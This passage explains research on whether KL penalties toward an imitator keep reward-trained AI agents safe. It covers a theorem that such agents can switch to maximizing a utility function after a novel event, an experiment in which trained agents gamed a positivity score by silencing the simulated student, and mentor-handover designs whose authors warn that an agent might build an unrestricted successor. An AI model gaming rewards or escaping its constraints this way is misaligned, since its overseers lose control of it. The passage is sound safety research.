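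Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitator will leave such openings whenever it faces something new. They consider Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that Byrnes discussed, which favors short programs. Suppose it is trained on a record of trusted people's actions, and an event $E$ then happens for the first time, such as the calendar reaching the year 2040. For every program that fits the record, a slightly longer one behaves identically until $E$ and then starts to maximize some utility function. The record gives no reason to prefer the first program, just as a record of only short tasks could not rule out Krueger's unlimited planner. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, then once $E$ happens the predictor must give at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to programs that maximize a utility function.

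Their main theorem states that in a new situation, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility while staying fairly close to the imitator. Write $\xi$ for the imitator, which also serves as the agent's model of the world, $U$ for the utility function and $x$ for the history so far. There is a constant $d$ such that, when an unprecedented event $E$ occurs, for any value $v$ below the highest that $\xi$ considers achievable, some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and

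$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big) \text{ bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The last term covers a number that the program needs in order to search for a good enough policy. (This is the bound that the proof gives; the theorem as printed is slightly looser.)

The bound does not depend on how the trusted people behave or on how long the agent acts after the event. If the terms add up to 20 bits, the agent needs a one-time budget of about 14 nats. After the agent has switched, its history contains maximizing behavior, so the imitator predicts more maximizing behavior.

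More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event still to come becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step one trillion, for instance, is new when it happens and very easy to describe. An agent can imitate people perfectly until such an event without using any of its budget, and then use all of it.

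Other ways of measuring closeness can be worse than a KL penalty. If developers instead limit the largest difference in the probability of any event to 0.1, the best policy under this limit moves 10% of its probability to whatever behavior scores highest, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of a trustworthy source. A KL penalty at least rules out acts the imitator never takes.

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. It is alarming only if near-maximal utility is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to find the dangerous strategy. Cohen and colleagues expect near-maximal utility to be dangerous for a capable agent with an imperfect measure.

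### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies. The agent's reward was another model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each reply sounded. Mixtral was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

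The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. They report on six agents, three with each budget, after discarding one that earned much less reward.

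The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so for more reward. The agents with 10 nats used most of them trying to force the student into silence, but could not. In both cases, the first few replies used most of the nats. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used very few.

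GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the divergence budget, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little protection, because an agent can diverge once in a way that changes its behavior for the rest of the conversation.

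A behavior that Mixtral shows in one conversation out of 22,000 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes, for example, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is further from the source than from the imitator. This is plausible, but they did not count silent teachers in the training data. Text from the web includes damaged transcripts and empty templates, so silence may be more common in the source than they assume. As they acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't test their claim that nearly optimal strategies are simple to describe, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it is optimal.

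Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows that the imitator is extreme by itself. Mixtral kept talking until the researchers trained it for reward. In the argument's 20-bit example, the ideal imitator has only about a one-in-a-million chance of switching to maximization by itself. Both failures need a reward maximizer that finds an unlikely behavior and makes it common. Even then, a moderate source is sometimes enough to keep the imitator moderate, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B after Khalifa and colleagues filtered out the hacks.

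An imitator can still be unsafe without reward training. If a source takes 100,000 bits to describe, the ideal predictor's total error bound of about 69,000 nats allows almost 7 million steps at which it gives 1% probability to an act the source would never take. Sampling at a low temperature can also change an imitator's behavior, as it did for the chess models that outplayed the players they imitated.

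### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, that can ask the demonstrator what to do. This imitator is pessimistic, meaning that it gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis about how people behave gives it, rather than averaging over the hypotheses. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. In this example, the imitator has three hypotheses, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

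| | Continue | Pause | Disable the alarm | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Third hypothesis | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Averaging imitator | 63% | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If one of the credible hypotheses is correct, the pessimistic imitator never takes an action more often than people would. A quantilizer also limits the ratio of its action probabilities to its source's, but the pessimistic imitator's limit is 1. Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator must therefore also be within 10 nats of the people it imitates. If people never disable the alarm, no policy within a finite number of nats of the imitator can disable it.

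The imitator keeps a hypothesis only if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the more likely ones. If the correct hypothesis starts with weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator never drops it. For a source that takes 100,000 bits to describe, $w$ is about $2^{-100{,}000}$, so $\alpha$ must be even smaller for this guarantee to hold. Almost any hypothesis that fits the record can then block an action, so the imitator may need to ask for help very often.

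The imitator makes fewer queries over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if the probability of a query at step $t$ is $t^{-0.4}$, the cubes have a finite sum, yet the imitator makes about 6,600 queries in the first million steps and never stops entirely. When nobody is available to answer, it has to refrain from acting.

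Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate this kind of imitator efficiently. One could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same hypothesis. They also expect the restriction to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

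*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical agent that maximizes reward most of the time but hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of $-L$ possible, where $L$ is very large. After an unprecedented event, programs that predict a reward of $-L$ from then on fit the record as well as the programs they are built from. If these programs have a combined weight of one in a million and $L$ is 2 million, the agent expects a value of at most −1, the threshold at which the mentor takes over. Giving weight to programs that make such simple switches makes this agent cautious, although it undermines the KL penalty.

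They prove that the agent's own optimization will never be the first to trigger an event $E$ if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the mentors would never cause some simple kind of catastrophe, the agent won't either. A catastrophe that takes many bits to describe needs a much larger $L$, which makes the agent hand over control more often.

The agent also lets a mentor act at random times, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The mentor's share of the time shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor would still be acting about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 26% around step one billion. The agent might need less help under other schedules.

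Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent requires too much computation for any computer to run exactly. It also can't distinguish harmful new events from beneficial ones, so it would avoid an achievement that was simple to describe if no mentor had managed it first. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
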